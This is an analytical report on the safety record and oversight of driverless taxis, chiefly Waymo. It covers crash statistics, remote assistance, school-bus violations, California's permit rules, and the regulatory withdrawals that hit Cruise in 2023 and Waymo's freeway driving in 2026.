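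Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better because they have no passengers to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those damaged only property, compared with 55% when somebody was inside. Airbag deployments provide a check on this effect because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same as injuries.

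Waymo's employees wrote the main studies, but this is less of a concern than it was, because they used crash reports that federal law requires and published the data so others could redo the calculations. IIHS, which has no stake in Waymo, used a different method and also found a large reduction. However, IIHS had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, since no national rule requires companies to report them. If Waymo overstated its mileage, both sets of results would be wrong.

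### How many miles a death rate needs

Deaths are too rare for any of these comparisons. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves on deaths alone. They used the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no worse:

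3.00 × 100,000,000 / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo had driven about 20 million miles by late 2020, nearly all of them supervised. No company could have driven enough miles to prove its cars safe before removing the drivers, and supervised miles would not have shown how safe the cars were without a driver anyway.

The US rate has since risen. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022 and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. At the rate of 1.25 used above for Tesla, the requirement is 240 million miles, which Waymo passed in the first half of 2026. But that requirement applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, both in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck the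 rider. Neither crash suggests a fault in Waymo's driving, but both have to count because the human rate also includes deaths in crashes involving drivers who did nothing wrong.

The national death rate is also the wrong comparison, because it includes freeways and rural roads and counts deaths, whereas Waymo's record counts cars involved in fatal crashes. In the IIHS data, which are a closer match, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

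| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at 1.25 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 380 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 504 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 620 million | 352 million |

Waymo's vehicles had been in at most three fatal crashes by June 2026, if the company's count of serious crashes is complete. With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, Waymo has slightly too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths against the local benchmark, and far too few against the national one. Waymo also says it has too few miles for such a result. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so another month without a fatal crash would have been enough for a significant result against the local benchmark.

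Passing the threshold would show only that Waymo is no deadlier than people. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take about 96 fatal events ((1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96), or 8.8 billion miles at Kalra and Paddock's rate. At Waymo's pace in early 2026 that would take more than 40 years, and the software changes much faster than that. The safety argument therefore relies mostly on injury and airbag statistics, and assumes that cars which rarely injure people rarely kill them. This is plausible because Waymo's cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or fall asleep, but it could be wrong if the cars had a fault that appeared only at high speed.

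### What a good average can hide

Waymo's average comes from ordinary streets. Analysts have complained that the cars have driven only on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes does not cover freeway work zones. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's cars repeatedly entered these zones before California restricted the cars in November 2026.

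The average also combines types of crash with very different reductions. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The IIHS data showed no reduction in crashes involving cyclists, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Waymo's larger data set shows 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes.

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision, such as driving past a stopped school bus. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) notes that such delays rarely appear in the reports companies must file. Waymo examines wrongful stops before approving a release, under the heading of "impeded progress", but does not publish the results.

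Other crashes count in the figures as a single minor injury. In January 2026, an empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica struck a nine-year-old who ran out between stopped cars. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the speed limit there was 25 mph and the child reported minor injuries. Investigators have not yet determined the cause. A careful parent might have driven more slowly past a line of cars dropping off children, but the crash rate does not show whether Waymo's software should have done so.

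Finally, the 271.3 million miles come from many software versions and more than one kind of car. A new release can look safer than it is, because even if its crash rate doubled, the overall rate would barely change in the first weeks. Every Waymo running the same release also shares the same faults, in all 15 metropolitan areas where the company operates, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately.

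## Waymo's remote assistants: the people who answer when the car asks

A safety driver can act on a danger the software misses. When Waymo removed its safety drivers, it kept people available to help, but in a much narrower role. They work at screens in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and they don't watch the cars drive. They see a car's surroundings only after it sends a request. The software therefore now determines when a human takes part, and no assistant sees the mistakes it makes when it is too confident to request help.

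### From question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains the process with the example of a construction site where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and the car can't tell which lane they close. A request goes through these steps:

1. The car sends a question, here which lane the cones close. Waymo's system passes it to a free assistant who has qualified for that type of request.
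2. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose.
3. The assistant answers. Depending on the request, the assistant may confirm a fact, mark a lane as closed, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.
4. The car checks the answer against its own sensor data and then follows, delays or rejects it. In one Waymo video, the car waits before taking a proposed path because a cyclist is about to enter it.
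5. The assistant returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from a different car.

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter of 17 February 2026 that the car stays in control while it waits for an answer, and usually resolves the question before one arrives. It sometimes asks even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra check. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether the car is clean. The letter is in the same collection as Interiano's reply for Aurora.

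Waymo's remote assistants cannot steer the cars. A senior team in the United States, which also deals with crashes and the police, can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. Tesla's staff may drive a taxi remotely at up to 10 mph. If advice doesn't get a stuck Waymo moving, someone has to go to it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that the Waymo blocking an ambulance after the Austin shooting moved only when a police officer got in and drove it away.

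This job doesn't require the long, uneventful watching that Uber's operator and Google's volunteers failed to sustain, because every request comes with a question to answer. But an assistant has to pick up each situation partway through. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in a quarter of an hour early to get a feel for the process, whereas Waymo's assistants typically spend only seconds on a request.

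### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant (3,000/70), but some of the cars would have been parked or charging, so each assistant had fewer moving cars to support.

The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If an assistant costs $30 an hour, like the safety driver in the earlier estimate, 70 assistants cost $2,100 an hour, or about 9 cents a mile, compared with about $2 a mile for safety drivers. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treats the staffing figure as an important clue to how far the service can grow.

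Markey and others object to the overseas staff partly because of the delay. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Sending the video and returning the answer therefore takes about 0.3 seconds with an American centre and 0.5 with one abroad. The assistant also needs time to look and decide, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The extra distance adds about 0.2 seconds to that. Waymo did not disclose the worst delays, which can't be inferred from a median.

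Even a short delay matters when the scene is changing. Axios' *Future of Mobility* relays a case from Missy Cummings, an engineer who has studied drone operators. A Waymo assistant told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow in the video, but the light had already turned red. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes what may be the same incident. In January 2024, a Waymo ran a red light after an assistant's incorrect instruction, and a moped rider who had a green light fell, apparently while reacting to the car.

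### A wrong answer in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on its side, were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what followed. Three cars overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent a request for remote assistance that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane next to the Waymo. Then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo did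 the same, and nobody crashed.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the Waymo did no worse than the traffic around it, but it had been doing better until the remote assistant answered. That answer was the kind of wrong intervention that counts against supervision in the formula at the start.

Waymo says its cars reject unsafe suggestions, and Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard system that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. This check should work well if an assistant proposes a path that would hit a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist. In Austin, though, the assistant answered a factual question about whether the bus's signals were active. The car had requested help because its software could not confirm this, so it probably had little basis for rejecting the answer. Once it accepted that the signals were off,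 driving past would have seemed legal. The car's ability to reject advice is therefore least useful when it lacks the information to check the answer.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". One possible reason is that loading school buses are rare among the vehicles that prompt this question, and people more often miss what they are looking for when it is rare, as the students sorting blood cells did. Waymo could test this by mixing recordings of loading school buses into assistants' practice requests. It could also require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, since a wrong "no" can put a child at risk, while a wrong "yes" causes a short wait.

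### A recall that did not end the violations

The Austin incident came after Waymo had supposedly fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses. The first known case happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA's account doesn't mention a remote assistant. The agency opened an investigation in October and thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

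Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 school bus violations and Atlanta's schools documented six. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

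The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the company could also have put safety drivers back in the cars. Small steps are safer only if a company will reverse them, and Waymo could have limited this reversal to one city and a few hours a day.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) puts that at almost three quarters of the cars Waymo owns. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency keeps the total confidential, according to a news blog post based on the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).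 Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

The update did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. It came about three months into the 2025 autumn term and was followed by most of a school year, during which the fleet also drove more. Most of the incidents could therefore have happened after the update even if it had halved the rate of violations.

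Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds, because someone has to notice a violation before a citation can be issued. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras, whereas Atlanta depends on bystanders to report violations. Schools were also closed for part of the period since March. Eight months without a citation in Austin would still be evidence of improvement there.

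NHTSA's query will examine what caused the later incidents. If other assistants gave wrong answers like the one in January, a software update that helps the car recognise buses would only partly solve the problem. Waymo would also have to change which answers the car accepts, or train and check its assistants differently.

### When many cars ask at once

Three weeks before one car received a wrong answer in Austin, many cars in San Francisco received their answers too late. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the "concentrated spike" in these requests created a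 backlog.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, though one car may account for several of them. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU reports in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that one waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended the service, and its own staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

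A simplified example shows how a team that normally has time to spare can fall so far behind. Suppose ten assistants take an average of 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, an average of 12 requests arrive each minute, at random times, and the assistants are busy 60% of the time. By the Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, only one request in ten has to wait, and the average wait across all requests is under a second.

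Then the power fails, and for half an hour 36 requests arrive each minute. The assistants still answer 20, so the queue grows by 16 a minute. When demand returns to normal, they can shorten the queue by only 8 requests a minute.

| Minutes after the power fails (invented figures) | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | Under a second |
| 10 | 160 | 8 minutes |
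| 30 (demand returns to normal) | 480 | 24 minutes |
| 60 | 240 | 12 minutes |
| 90 | None | Under a second |

Although demand triples for only half an hour, the delays last an hour and a half. Twenty assistants could keep up with the surge, but they would be idle 70% of the time on ordinary days.

Real queues can be shorter or longer than this one. Many cars resolve their own questions and withdraw the request, which shortens the queue. But a waiting car can block others, which then need help too. Smith suspects in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that companies also sort and assign requests poorly, which can lengthen delays more than a staff shortage alone would. In a jam, for example, assistants may have to free the car at the front before they can help those behind it.

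A shared pool works well when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because when Phoenix is busy, other cities are usually quiet. A power cut removes that advantage because every car in the area follows the same rule about dark signals, so many can need help at once. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked more like an "operational management failure" than a fault in the cars' software. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said that it can bring in more assistants as demand rises, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company could not say how many staff it had added for surges. California law has since required companies to answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds.

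Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars request help less often. It can now notify the fleet of a regional power cut, and the cars then don't contact an assistant before crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. The immediate reason for this further reduction in human oversight was that the assistants had become a bottleneck. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to its current scale.

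There was also some evidence that the cars could handle dark signals. According to Waymo, they crossed more than 7,000 that day without incident. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 2,300 crossings. Assistants had confirmed an unknown share of the crossings, so the figure partly reflects their help. Still, the change was probably right, because stopping at a junction and taking turns is a simple rule, and the stalled cars were obstructing ambulances and fire engines.

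Waymo says that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, and that staffing will change accordingly. If the number of cars per assistant rises as requests fall, the next surge will be harder to handle if it involves a problem the cars have not learned to solve. An earthquake or a communications failure could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once, with fewer people available for each. By October 2026, Claims Journal was relaying reports that Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 cars. At 43 cars per assistant, that fleet would need about 465 people on duty, and Waymo presumably hopes to need far fewer.

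### Markey's inquiry and the companies' reply

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, and his office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the seven companies would say how often its assistants step in. Only Waymo used assistants overseas, who hold Philippine driving licences, although Waymo says it trains them on American road rules. One-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, though May Mobility's worst case was 500. Research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

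The report's strongest point is its use of the Austin school bus incident to challenge the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also raises the question of whether the remote assistant involved had an American licence or saw outdated video. The assistant was in Michigan, so the incident is poor evidence against the Philippine staff. Outdated video seems an unlikely explanation, because the bus's stop arms were out both when the Waymo stopped and when the Waymo drove on.

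The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their cars get remote help. May Mobility argued that the numbers would mislead because each company counts differently. Waymo said in its letter that the figures were trade secrets and that the raw number of requests reveals little, since the car resolves most of them before anyone replies. That is a fair objection to publishing the raw count alone, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the car's plan. The staffing figure doesn't show how often the cars get help either. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without pause could handle at most 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The true rate could be anywhere below that, and the limit would be higher if answers took less time.

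The companies distinguish advising a vehicle from driving it. Aurora says that if no assistant responds, its truck itself makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Waymo says that its software remains responsible for the driving and that requests are not designed to help the car avoid imminent collisions. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) adds that a system that recognises the limits of its competence and asks for help is well designed. Taxi drivers also radio their dispatchers, and a car with nobody to ask would have to guess or stay where it was.

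Koopman rejects the distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. His example is an assistant who tells a car what colour a traffic light is. Reading the light is part of driving, so the assistant has done some of the driving without touching a control. Waymo had described the assistant's information as just one additional input, and Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also an input. He also objects that a car cannot bear legal responsibility because it is not a legal person.

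The companies are right under SAE International's definitions, which separate remote assistance from remote driving. But Level 4 also requires a system to handle its own failures. In Smith's view, a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for an answer, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3. By that standard, some of the Waymos in San Francisco fell short of Level 4 during the power cut.

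How often the assistants are wrong, and what happens when they are, matters more for safety than the label. Waymo should be able to estimate the error rate, because it logs every interaction, scores samples of its assistants' answers for correctness and suspends their certification after a mistake. In 2025 it also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit the programme, including its training and daily operations. TÜV SÜD found that Waymo followed the industry's best practice for remote assistance, but Waymo has not published its assistants' error rate or the share of wrong answers that its cars reject.

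## California's permits: how permission to drive without a human is given and withdrawn

Waymo's Safety Board approves each software release, but in California the company also needs the state's permission to run cars without drivers. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one and a third for serving the public. A company must therefore apply before each step that removes human oversight, and the DMV can return it to the previous step. The DMV did this to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023, and to Waymo, for freeway driving only, in November 2026.

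### The three permits

The current rules date from 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the steps in order and the distance a company must drive at each.

| Step | Who is in the vehicle | Test miles, light vehicles | Test miles, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained person in the driver's seat, ready to take over at once; no paying passengers | 50,000 | 500,000 |
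| Driverless testing | Nobody at the wheel; no paying passengers | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Deployment | Paying passengers or freight | 25,000 more for a major change | 250,000 more for a major change |

California previously excluded heavy vehicles, those rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more, from the programme. Their makers may drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, have sued to have the heavy-truck rules repealed. They argue that the DMV adopted the rules through a fundamentally flawed process and should have studied the consequences first (Teamsters, 2026).

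Besides the miles, a company that wants to deploy driverless cars has to file evidence of safety. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a description of its safety case and a year of crash reports, hard-braking events and cases in which a car got stuck in a traffic lane and somebody had to move it. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists what the description must cover, including when the cars call for remote assistance and the average and maximum delays on the connection, whereas Waymo gave Senator Markey only median delays.

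The DMV approves the application if the evidence convinces it that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The deployment rules set no maximum crash rate, so the DMV relies on judgment, as Waymo does.

Some of the new rules address problems that San Francisco's power cut exposed. Since July 2026, companies running driverless cars have had to answer emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what the car is doing. When officials close off an area in an emergency, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Remote assistants and remote drivers must meet new standards for licences and training.

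Police can now also issue a company a notice of noncompliance when its car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The notice carries no fine under the deployment rules. It mainly helps the DMV learn about dangerous driving that didn't end in a crash.

Robotaxi companies answer to a second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which controls passenger services and fares. Inside Global Tech notes that the DMV's new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. Waymo had to update its passenger safety plan when it expanded its service area and added a new vehicle, and the commission approved the updated plan in August, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

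According to a paper from the California Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, and six have received permits to test without one. Only three have ever received a permit for the last step, deploying driverless vehicles.

### Nuro goes back to a safety driver

Nuro, a Californian company, was the first of the three. It received a driverless testing permit in April 2020 and a deployment permit that December, for small delivery vehicles with no room for a person. They were allowed to drive only in fair weather, at up to 25 mph, on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph in parts of two counties.

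Nuro has since changed its business. In July 2025 it agreed to supply the software for a taxi service that Uber plans to run with at least 20,000 Lucid electric SUVs. It began testing the SUVs around San Francisco at the end of that year, with safety drivers inside. Nuro was supervising its software again, five years after receiving permission to deploy, because a large car carrying passengers at city speeds can do far more harm than a slow delivery vehicle.

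Under the 2026 rules, a company with a deployment permit must apply again before it adds a new model, area or type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or drops a weather restriction. Nuro's taxis involve several of these changes. The California Assembly's paper is unclear about whether one or two companies still hold driverless deployment permits, and so about whether Nuro has kept its own.

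A newcomer must test for 50,000 miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one. An existing permit holder such as Nuro needs only 25,000 miles to move from delivery vehicles to taxis, and may drive all of them under supervision. As written, the mileage requirement would let Nuro make this change without any driverless testing in the new car. The DMV can demand more information, and Nuro would have to file an updated safety case, but the easier route removes the main advantage of California's steps, which is that a company must first show how its system performs without a supervisor.

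### What 50,000 miles can show

Fifty thousand miles of testing is enough to expose frequent faults. If a car gets stuck once every 5,000 miles, the test should produce about ten such cases, and the chance of seeing none is less than one in 20,000. The company must also drive the miles throughout its intended operating conditions, so it cannot repeat one easy loop as Uber did in Tempe.

The distance is much less informative about injuries. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash are compatible with a rate of up to 60 per million miles (3/50,000). Waymo estimates the human rate in San Francisco at 6.71 per million, so a test there without an injury crash would rule out only rates above about nine times the human rate. A system with three times the human rate would average one injury crash in 50,000 miles and have a 37% chance of having none. The test is almost useless for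 deaths, since it is 4,800 times too short for the comparison with the national death rate described earlier.

During the first 50,000 miles, a safety driver is also preventing crashes, as Waymo's operators did in Phoenix. The driverless miles are therefore better evidence of how safely the vehicle drives on its own than the same distance under supervision.

A company can update its software or enlarge its fleet without applying for a new permit, though both changes can affect safety. It could pass the test with 20 cars, then put 2,000 on the same streets running a later version of the software. If a fault is too rare to show up in the test, the larger fleet would expose many more people to it. Large fleets also accumulate miles quickly, and Waymo's whole fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours.

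A much higher mileage threshold would shut out smaller companies. Only the largest could afford even a few million test miles, and none could drive hundreds of millions without revenue from customers. A small company can meet the present threshold of 50,000 miles, since ten cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 50 days. This threshold screens out obviously unready systems. Protection against rarer faults has to come later, from reports of what goes wrong and from the DMV's power to withdraw permission.

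### Cruise: a second movement after the crash

Cruise expanded shortly before it lost its permits. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because driverless cars had repeatedly obstructed firefighters. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

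On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and then fled. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, reaching about 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

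The car moved because its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was designed to pull out of traffic after one. Pulling out of traffic is often the right response, and California asks companies to explain how a failing car will move clear of the traffic lanes where practicable. But it was disastrous with a person under the car, and nobody had to approve it. A safety driver who had just felt the car hit someone would very probably have kept it still and got out to look. The initial collision might have injured the woman badly even with a person at the wheel, so the clearest harm from having no supervisor came when the car moved again.

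Cruise met the DMV the next day. In its suspension order, the DMV wrote that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the second movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

Cruise paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the dispute, and the firm published its findings in January 2024. It found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some of them from seeing it clearly. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging and did not point it out, hoping that regulators would notice it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

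On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere in the United States, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

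Withholding the information had further consequences. Cruise had also omitted the dragging from a crash report to NHTSA, and in 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. It later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid another $500,000. Its chief executive had already resigned. Cruise returned to the road in other states with people at the wheel, but it never regained its driverless permits in California. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on the company, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

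The DMV could have dealt with a software fault through a recall and a short suspension. The missing information was a harder problem, because after deployment there is no supervisor in the car and the regulator depends on the company to report what happened. If it cannot trust those reports, it has no good basis for letting the cars keep driving.

### Waymo: cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company's cars had already driven on California's freeways for years. Waymo therefore had far more than the minimum experience, but its cars still had trouble with construction zones.

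Freeway construction is hard to test by counting miles. Crews often close lanes at night, and each closure has its own pattern of cones, signs and trucks. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a full closure once every 5,000 freeway miles. The 25,000 miles now required before a company adds a new type of road would include about five closures. Even if the car handled all five correctly, its failure rate at closures could still be as high as 45%, because a system with that rate would pass five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

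On 18 May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. In June it filed a federal recall report that, according to Potter, described more than a dozen such incidents. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) puts the recall at nearly 4,000 vehicles and says a software update improved how the cars recognise a scene and choose a route. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported on 29 July that freeway rides were returning.

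The fix lasted about fourteen weeks, until 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which a patrol car weaves across the lanes to slow everyone behind it. Potter reports that an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to make it slow down. Another driver's video of the encounter spread widely online.

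On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It announced the order six days later. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV's spokesperson said the cars had done so despite earlier restrictions and corrective action after the May incidents.

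The 2026 rules define an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of causing or worsening a severe injury before an investigation can finish. The definition covers what the Cruise car did after its first stop, which made an existing injury worse. It also covers a car that drives past cones towards workers on foot, even if nobody has been hurt.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collision or injury, and called the events "largely isolated incidents". Waymo is right about the outcome, but this is limited reassurance because it depended partly on where the workers happened to be standing. More than a dozen earlier incursions, and a recall meant to prevent them, make it hard to see the events as isolated. Three cars in one closure also suggest a shared fault, because cars running the same software tend to misread the same scene in the same way.

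Waymo reports a 95% reduction in serious crashes, but that figure excludes freeways. Under the restriction, its passengers may travel in human-driven cars, whose drivers also enter construction zones and have more crashes than Waymo on ordinary streets. If Waymo's freeway driving was safer overall than human driving, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody has published the figures needed to check this. The fault also endangers road workers, who gain nothing from a passenger's safer ride, and Waymo had already had one chance to fix it.

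Waymo went further than the DMV required and also paused freeway rides in its other markets. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where the cars had used freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on surface streets continues, and Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week.

Freeway testing continues too, with what Waymo calls a trained autonomous specialist in the car. Waymo has therefore returned to the first of California's steps on freeways, with a person again watching the software in the conditions where it failed. Specialists can stop a car before it reaches a work crew, and each takeover gives engineers another case to study. But a month without an incursion could be due to either better software or alert specialists, so Waymo will need to replay the takeovers in simulation to tell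 the difference.

As of mid-November the restriction was still in force, and the DMV had given no date for ending it. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that Waymo must first provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating conditions.

### How the two withdrawals compare

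| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A car dragged an injured pedestrian, and the DMV found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information | Cars kept entering freeway work zones, and one tried to pass a police traffic break |
| Injuries | One person, severely | None reported |
| Time from the latest trigger to the order | 22 days after the crash, 11 after the DMV received the full video | 5 days after the traffic break, 6 after the Route 101 closure |
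| Permission withdrawn | All driverless operation in California | Driverless operation on California freeways |
| What the company could still do | Test with safety drivers | Carry passengers on surface streets, and test on freeways with specialists |
| Outcome | Cruise never regained its driverless permits | Restriction in force in mid-November |

The DMV acted faster against Waymo, although Waymo's cars had hurt nobody. KQED dates the November incidents a few days later than Potter does, which would make the response even faster. But the order came almost six months after the incursions on 18 May. In that time the DMV tried milder measures, Waymo changed its software, and its cars returned to the freeways.

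The Waymo order was also much narrower. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, area, type of road, hours or weather, or require a test driver in the car. A regulator that can only shut down a whole service has a strong reason to wait until someone is badly hurt, because a shutdown may destroy the company. Waymo loses some longer trips and some revenue without freeways, so the DMV could act on a warning. A narrow restriction is also easier to lift, so a mistaken one does less harm.

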